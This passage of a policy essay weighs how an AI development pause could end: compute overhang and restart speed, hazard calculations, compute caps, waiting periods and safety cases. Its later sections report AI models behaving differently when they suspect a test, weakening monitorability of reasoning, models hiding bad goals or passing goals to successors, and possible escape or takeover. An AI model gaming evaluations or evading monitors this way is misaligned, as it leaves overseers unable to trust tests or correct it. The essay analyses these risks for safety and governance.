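Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If that continues during a one-year pause and the number of chips quadruples, a lab could restart with 12 times as much effective computing power. Without a pause, it would have made the same gain, but it would have built several models along the way and learned from each. Bostrom makes a similar point about the rest of the world, which would meet much stronger AI after a pause without having had a chance to adapt to weaker versions.

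Chips and methods may also do more together than separately. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help more in larger training runs. In one of his made-up examples, a method saves about 10 percent of the computing in a small run but 75 percent in a run 100,000 times as large. Researchers limited to small experiments during a pause might therefore collect methods that look minor and not discover how much they matter until the first big run afterwards. They might also discard some of the best ones.

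### When a faster restart is safer

Gan considers a lab whose safety research achieves nothing, which leaves only the effect of the extra chips. A 12-month pause at the beginning of the takeoff adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the existing model stays in use for another year. After the restart, the lab gets through the rest of the takeoff 6.8 months faster than it would have without the pause, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. The net reduction is 0.173, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70 percent.

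In this scenario, the pause helps only because the overhang makes the lab move faster through the dangerous capability levels after waiting at a safe one. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, the model in use is about 250 times as dangerous as the one at the beginning, so spending even a few weeks less at that level greatly reduces risk.

A later pause reduces the risk after the restart by about as much, but the lab has a more dangerous model in use while it waits. A 12-month pause that starts in month 12.8 or later adds more risk than it removes. The result also depends on how sharply the danger rises with capability. If the model in use were equally dangerous at every capability level, any 12-month pause would raise the risk, because the lab would take 5.2 months longer in total. With a 36-month takeoff, a pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points instead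 of 4.7.

When safety research works, a sudden restart reduces its benefit. After a year's pause with the usual amount of safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if the lab returns to its old pace. By Gan's formulas, it is 52 percent if the lab restarts suddenly. After a sudden restart, the lab spends less time with dangerous models in use, but it reaches each new level of capability sooner, when its researchers have learned less.

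The loss is larger if every chip served customers during the pause, because the year then produces only six months' worth of safety research. The takeoff lasts another 11.2 months, bringing the total to 17.2 months' worth, compared with 18 for a lab that never paused. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent after a sudden restart and 57 percent if the lab returns to its old pace. If the freed chips do safety research instead, the chances are 20 and 15 percent, respectively.

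### If speed itself is dangerous

These figures all assume that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly a lab does it. That could be roughly true if the danger comes from the new model itself, for example because its training happened to give it bad goals. It is less plausible if people prevent disasters by noticing problems in one model before moving to the next. A lab that trains a new model every two months has less time to test each one than a lab that trains one every four months, and it may start the next before anyone understands what went wrong with the last.

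*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies the same question for technology in general. *Strategy* (2026), an essay about the paper, quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing the same dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk. But if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition riskier. They still conclude that some growth is safer than none whenever existing technology carries any risk. Gan cites their paper when acknowledging that a rapid catch-up after a pause could add danger.

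Gan doesn't calculate how much, but a hypothetical extension of the model can illustrate it. Suppose the danger of each step is proportional to speed to the power b. If b is 0, speed doesn't affect the danger, and if b is 1, doubling the speed doubles it.

Compare the same milestone with and without a pause. A lab that reaches it D months late has more chips, so it moves e^(gD) times as fast, where g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, 0.058. It has also had D more months of safety research, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−mD), where m is again 0.086. The danger of the step therefore changes by a factor of

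e^(bgD) × e^(−mD) = e^((bg − m)D)

This is greater than 1 only if b is greater than m/g, which is about 1.5. The length of the delay affects the size of the change but not its direction. At b = 1.5, doubling the speed makes each step 2.8 times as dangerous.

The next table shows the chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, with the pause at the beginning and the usual amount of safety research. Without a pause, that chance is 75 percent.

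| Length of pause | Return to the old pace | Sudden restart, b = 0 | Sudden restart, b = 1 | Sudden restart, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40% | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| 24 months | 18% | 28% | 45% | 69% |
| 36 months | 8.5% | 14% | 34% | 76% |

If b is 0 or 1, a longer pause still helps. If b is 2, a second year adds no benefit, and a third makes the pause slightly worse than no pause. A 12-month pause would lower the overall risk until b reached about 2.7. Individual steps become more dangerous once b passes 1.5, but the pause also reduces the time the lab spends with dangerous models in use.

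Nobody has measured b, and the limit of 1.5 depends on m, which is based on a judgment about how well safety research works. If research were half as productive, a sudden restart would make each step more dangerous once b passed 0.75. The limit would also fall if lessons from old models didn't apply to new ones, or if the lab moved its safety researchers to capability work after the restart. If research achieved nothing, the modest benefit Gan finds would disappear once b reached about 0.64, and at b = 1 a 12-month pause would raise the chance of catastrophe to 78 percent.

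Better methods would lower the limit too, because they make g larger. If they tripled every year what each chip could do for capability research, on top of the growth in chips, g would be 0.104 and the limit about 0.83. But Gan assumes that extra chips speed up capability research and not safety research, which depends only on the share of chips. If more chips also sped up safety research, it could keep up better after a sudden restart.

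### Restarting with fewer chips

A lab can avoid the rush by using a smaller share of its chips for capability research. After a year's pause it has four times as much computing power, so one eighth of the total equals half of what it had before. If the lab limits capability research to one eighth, it can follow its original path exactly a year late, with the other seven eighths available for customers and safety research.

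Customers lose surprisingly little in the long run from this kind of restart. Gan considers labs that put every chip into safety research during the pause and then follow the original path with a limited share of their chips. The figures for lost services compare the value customers receive with what they would have received at full speed, assuming no catastrophe.

| Time spent on safety research only | Use of chips after the restart | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
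|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.5% capability, 5% safety, 82.5% customers | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| 12 months | 12.5% capability, 87.5% safety | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months | 21% capability, 40% safety, 39% customers | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The losses over five years are small because most of the value comes after the takeoff, when AI is best and chips are most plentiful. But few companies could go two years without half their usual services, let alone all of them. A government that wanted this kind of pause might have to let some chips keep serving customers and accept either a higher risk or a longer pause.

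The limit has to be tighter after a longer pause. By the same reasoning, the lab needs only one thirty-second of its chips after two years and less than 1 percent after three. Better methods would reduce these shares further. If methods developed during a one-year pause made each chip three times as productive, one twenty-fourth of the chips would be enough instead of one eighth. A regulator who ignored the improvement and allowed one eighth would get a restart about 1.7 times as fast as intended.

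Breaking the limit in secret also becomes easier. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of chips, as in Plan A, but nobody controlled the supply of new ones, after three years the hidden chips alone could support faster research than the whole lab carried out before the pause.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to enforce such limits. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. The proposal is for a slowdown without a pause, but the same audits could keep a restart slow, and a government could set them up before it needed to pause. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would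 use the year to prepare a more lasting agreement.

A lab that follows the original path a year late moves through the dangerous part just as fast. In Gan's scenario, a lab at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in three months. Lifland and colleagues think slowing down matters most at the end of the takeoff, because moving too quickly is more dangerous then and smarter AI can make better use of the extra time. They criticize fixed shares because most of the time gained comes at low levels of capability. A better limit might therefore start near one eighth and tighten as the models approach the level of top experts.

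A careful restart also uses up more of the lab's lead. Under the limit, every milestone arrives 12 months late, whereas after a sudden restart the lab makes up 6.8 of those months by the end. A company with rivals close behind would be under great pressure to recover those 6.8 months, so the limit would have to apply to its rivals as well.

An uncontrolled unpause has no such limit, and each developer has to assume that the others are restarting as fast as they can. Developers might then move faster than in Gan's model of a sudden restart, where a lab still uses half its chips for customers and safety. A lab that put every chip into capability research after a year's pause would start at 2.8 times its pre-pause speed, instead of twice, and would do almost no safety research with its chips.

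### Whether the chips would be there

The overhang will be smaller than these calculations suggest if companies buy fewer chips during a pause, for example because investors lose interest, as wolajacy fears. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a lab would restart at its old pace. If computing power doubled once during a year's pause instead of quadrupling, research would restart at 1.4 times its old pace rather than double.

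How much this helps probably depends on how long the pause lasts. In the first year, companies would still be receiving chips and finishing data centers they had already paid for, and they would expect to need them soon. After five years, investors might have stopped funding more computing capacity than customers could use. The estimate that research would be twice as fast after a one-year pause is therefore more believable than the estimate of a one-month takeoff after a five-year pause. However, governments might keep buying chips for military reasons after private investors had lost interest.

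Serving customers could also slow the restart. A lab that uses its chips to serve paying customers would have to divert some of them to train a new model, and lose income. A lab without close rivals might do this gradually, but a lab in a race would probably accept the loss, and its investors might even demand it.

Some supporters of a pause would go further and stop the growth of computing power. This would remove the largest part of the overhang in Gan's model, but it might slow AI less than people expect. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on how the company's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he thought a developer might stay at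 the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of them were among the most capable in the world. A rule that only capped training at that level would therefore have allowed much of that year's progress. As methods improved, companies could train better models every year without exceeding the cap.

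A freeze on all of a company's chips would do more than a limit on the size of each training run. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs use so much of it to run experiments, generate data and train models by trial and error. Methods have improved quickly while computing power was growing quickly, and progress would probably slow if researchers could no longer run more experiments each year.

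*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Labor includes work done by AI. If labor doubles in a year and research computing quadruples, progress becomes 2.7 times as fast. If labor doubles but the chips stay the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. In this example, a freeze on research computing would therefore prevent much of the acceleration, but not all of it. The exponents are rough, and labor might not double without more chips, since AI researchers need chips to run on.

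A chip freeze by itself is therefore more like a slowdown than a pause. Frontier capabilities keep advancing as methods improve, and companies use each improvement when they find it instead of saving it for a restart. Lifting the freeze should then cause a smaller jump than ending a pause during which chips had piled up, unless manufacturers had kept making and storing chips. But a freeze would not guarantee any time at a fixed level of capability. If the next model turned out to be too dangerous to build, governments would have to stop companies from training it on the chips they already had.

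## Whether the conditions for resuming can be measured

A government with the power to stop dangerous models still has to work out which models are dangerous. Carlsmith thinks safe development depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a step would be, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high. A pause is a way of holding back, but ending it well requires judging accurately how risky it would be to resume.

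People have proposed four main kinds of condition for resuming development: risk ceilings, safety cases, compute caps and waiting periods. Risk ceilings and safety cases depend on how dangerous a model is, which nobody can observe directly. Inspectors can verify compute caps and waiting periods by checking chips and dates, but a company could meet either condition with an unsafe model.

### Four conditions

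| Condition | What someone has to observe | Who judges | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe in the coming months | Several outside assessors | The estimates are wrong, or companies put pressure on the assessors |
| Safety case | Evidence that a particular model is safe enough for the next step | The company argues, then outside reviewers or a government agency decide | The model hides a problem, or reviewers miss a flaw in the argument |
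| Compute cap | The share of chips that do capability research | Auditors with access to the company's records | Companies mislabel research, or better methods make each chip more useful |
| Waiting period | When a model was ready, and which models help with research | Auditors inside the company | The wait ends before anyone has understood the model |

To apply a risk ceiling, Lifland and colleagues would give outside assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's plans for a set period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates. Assessors have to forecast the risk because the absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence that it is low. Even if the risk were constant, the world would have to go 25 years without a catastrophe before assessors could conclude from that record alone, with 95 percent confidence,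 that the risk was below 1 percent a month.

Whether a company may continue can therefore depend on who assesses its risk. Suppose three assessors put the company's monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent. The average is about 2 percent, which exceeds a 1 percent ceiling. Without the highest estimate, the average is 0.6 percent and the company may continue. The assessors also have to agree on what they are estimating. Lifland and colleagues point out that an AI takeover would probably involve many steps, and that people could reasonably say that a takeover has happened when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data center, or only much later.

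A ceiling of 1 percent a month is also extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, so the chance over a month of nonstop flight would be less than one in a million.

A safety case doesn't need a number, but reviewers still have to decide whether its argument is good enough. Assessors can also use safety cases to estimate the risk and compare it with a ceiling. Under either condition, a company can get credit for precautions other than slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to give the next model its own goals, it should take the model out of use, and training the next one more slowly would be a poor substitute. A company might also choose a design that people can understand better, even if that design needs ten times as much computing power.

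Compute caps are easier to check. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, for which companies would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for customers. Any job that helps make models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also helps with safety. Larsen and Dean admit that this category is hard to define precisely, and they would use a mix of AI and human judgment to sort the jobs.

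Companies would have reasons to classify doubtful uses of their chips as permitted. A company could also pay a customer to generate training data on its chips and sell the data back, which would look like ordinary business. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. They would also make companies publish the code and results from chips reserved for safety research, so a company that used those chips for capability research would bear the full expense and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

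### A level of safety and a restart date

Gan shows that unless a government knows something about how productive safety research is, it cannot guarantee both that the danger will stay below some limit and that development will resume in time to keep ahead of rivals.

In Gan's scenario, three companies may together create a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety research, the AI at the end of the takeoff would create a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If every chip did safety research, they would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual. They would need at least

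ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / (0.0861 × 2.74) ≈ 17.2 months

where 0.0861 is the usual monthly rate at which research reduces hazard. The takeoff may last 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay, so there is enough time. But if research is only a fraction p as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum becomes 17.2/p months. That is more than 30 if p is below 0.57, and then no rule can keep both promises.

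Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it assumes that every chip goes to safety research, which leaves none for development. Under Gan's policy, a lab does safety research for a year and then restarts development with fewer chips. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed and every spare chip goes to safety research. At that productivity, an 8 percent chance of catastrophe remains. Whether a better policy would work at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69 is unknown.

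The table shows how long a delay the ceiling requires if the government gives up the 12-month deadline. The figures follow from Gan's formulas.

| Productivity, as a share of Gan's assumed value | Shortest delay any rule could need | Delay under Gan's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 4.5 months |
| 69% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 57% | 12 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 23 months |
| 25% | 4.2 years | 5.2 years |
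| 10% | 12.8 years | 15.3 years |

The government could instead keep the deadline and raise the ceiling. But if it couldn't rule out that research was only a quarter as productive as assumed, the lowest ceiling it could guarantee would be about 0.48 a month. That rate is equivalent to a 38 percent chance of catastrophe each month at the end of the takeoff.

A lower starting risk makes the promises easier to keep if the ceiling stays the same. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. But Gan lowers the ceiling along with the starting risk, which leaves the minimum unchanged.

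A regulator therefore can't promise both a level of safety and a restart date without evidence on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. At the productivity Gan assumes, ordinary safety research halves the danger about every eight months. To promise both under Gan's policy, the regulator would have to rule out a halving time longer than about 12 months. No policy would allow both promises unless the regulator could rule out a halving time longer than about 14 months.

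Rules about compute avoid the measurement problem because they don't require models to reach a set level of safety before release. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before knowing how well safety research works, unless safety research also makes models more capable. One such rule moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any model. If the research turns out to be less productive, the models still arrive on the same dates, and the public may not know that it faces a higher risk.

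### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal in November for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve its successors is meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay that this wait and Anthropic's 14-day trial would cause:

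| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that beats top experts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone is delayed by more than the length of the wait because the delays compound. Researchers build each new model with help from a weaker one than they would otherwise have used, so the new model arrives late and its own waiting period starts late.

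These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that made many small improvements might hardly have to wait. Lifland welcomes the idea, partly because the 14-day trial gives Anthropic practice, but wants a longer period. In August, he and his colleagues had suggested nine months.

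Longer waits bring diminishing returns, at least in Gan's scenario, because people continue their research with older models and more chips. By Gan's formulas, making researchers use models that are three months old delays the end of the takeoff by about three and a half months, but delaying it by 12 months requires making them use models that are 21 months old.

A waiting period still has advantages over a cap on compute. It slows progress more at high levels of capability, and it has the largest effect if AI greatly speeds up research, which is when a slowdown matters most. People who doubt that AI will speed up research that much have less reason to object to the rule. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, and a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage the training of the next one.

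To enforce a 90-day wait before companies use a new model for AI research, auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. An exception for safety research would let companies use the model to study its own faults, but they could also label other work as safety research. The wait would also end on a fixed date, whatever testers had found. If they found on day 80 that the model lies about its goals, the rule alone would still let the company use it for research ten days later.

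### How good the assessments are now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a real safety case. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It presents each argument as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

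Several modest arguments can combine into a strong one if they are independent. If four such arguments each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they cut them to one eighty-first. The reduction would be much smaller if the arguments shared a weakness, such as models behaving well whenever they identify a situation as a possible test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may identify possible tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

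METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

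This kind of reassurance is almost useless for deciding whether to resume development, because the fact that one model is too weak to do much harm is no reason to think a stronger one would be safe. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can't easily check who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at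 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

Another difficulty is that models can notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a suspicion doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic used tools that look inside the model and found that the suspicion shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure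 the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

How much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test greatly affects what testers can conclude. Suppose they see no dangerous behavior in 1,000 trials. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, they can be 95 percent confident that it behaves dangerously less than 0.3 percent of the time. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 percent of trials, only the other 40 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Testers can then be 95 percent confident only that it behaves dangerously less than about 7 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

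Testers can also read the text in which a model reasons before acting, and monitors use the same text to stop an agent before it does harm. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A safety case that depends on monitoring could therefore fail for the next model even if nobody relaxes any safeguards.

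A risk ceiling requires even more than a safety case, because someone has to turn the evidence into a numerical estimate. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that METR's existing risk report contained no numerical estimates.

### Safety cases or compute caps

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that becomes dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. In his second essay, he argues that the danger depends on choices such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. A safety case covers those choices, whereas a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally.

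In August, Lifland and colleagues largely shared this ideal. Their best guess was that a risk ceiling with outside assessors would be the best system if governments could run it well. By December, Lifland disagreed with Amodei and preferred compute caps. His reply links to an AI Futures Project post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The phrase "right now" suggests that the group objects mainly to the timing.

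Much of the case for caps is that they would be harder to abuse than assessors' judgments about safety. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a government could use vague judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a cap applies equally to every frontier company. Officials could still take bribes to ignore a breach, but investigators could check the chip records against the limit. They would struggle to prove that an assessor's opinion was biased. Lifland and colleagues also feared that a badly run system of safety cases would crowd out rules that are harder to game.

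Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models. He thinks that contested judgments "seem intractable to avoid" with today's science of risk assessment, but that leaving them to the companies would be worse. So both sides accept some role for safety cases but disagree about whether these should set the speed of development.

The assessments of 2026 are a reason to prefer caps for that purpose. If experts with access to a company's private data can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator shouldn't rely on such judgments alone to hold companies back. Caps also have a serious gap, because a company can stay under one and still train a model that escapes. A government could use both, with a cap that always applies and safety cases that can stop a company but can't let it go faster than the cap allows. If reviewers wrongly approved a model, it would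 at least have arrived slowly. The government would give up one advantage of safety cases, that they let companies move faster when it is safe.

The records that a cap requires would also support safety cases. Larsen and Dean point out that without these records, a company could apply its safeguards to most of its chips but not to the chips it hid.

### What evidence would justify lifting a halt

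The evidence has to be strong enough to change the minds of people who start out worried. Suppose officials think the next model has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and want to be 99 percent sure. A safe model always passes a certain test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. Passing five independent tests of this kind would be enough. If an unsafe model recognized the tests and passed 95 percent of the time, officials would need 63 passes. In practice even 63 might not be enough, because a model that recognized one test would probably recognize the others.

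Researchers therefore have to show that their tests can catch an unsafe model. One team could train some models to have hidden bad goals, and another could try to pick them out without knowing which they were. If the second team caught 19 out of 20 and raised no false alarms, a clean result would raise the officials' confidence that a model is safe from 80 to nearly 99 percent. The real improvement could be smaller, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

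Evidence about the productivity of safety research is harder to get, because a halt rules out the obvious experiment of building a stronger model and seeing whether the old safety methods still work. Researchers could run a version of this experiment with existing models by developing a method using only models from 2024, predicting how well it would work on models from 2026, and then checking. Repeated success would show that safety knowledge carries over to stronger models, as Gan's calculations assume, but not how much that knowledge lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

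Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field isn't yet ready to verify safety claims. She works with METR but was giving her own views. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that most company claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators.

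Redactions would matter especially in an international halt. China would have no reason to accept an American company's safety case if most of the important evidence were blacked out, and the same would apply in reverse. Companies would have less to lose by sharing secrets during a halt, because rivals couldn't use what they learned until development resumed.

Even with better evidence, officials could approve only a limited step, as they do in Plan A's stages, and keep a cap and a waiting period in force while they studied the new model.

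The evidence for a step toward resuming development will often be unclear. Officials therefore need to decide before the tests which results would allow the step, and whether the halt continues if the results are mixed. They also need to prevent companies from rewriting the conditions. For example, METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold for automated research that Anthropic wrote itself and updated after its previous risk report.
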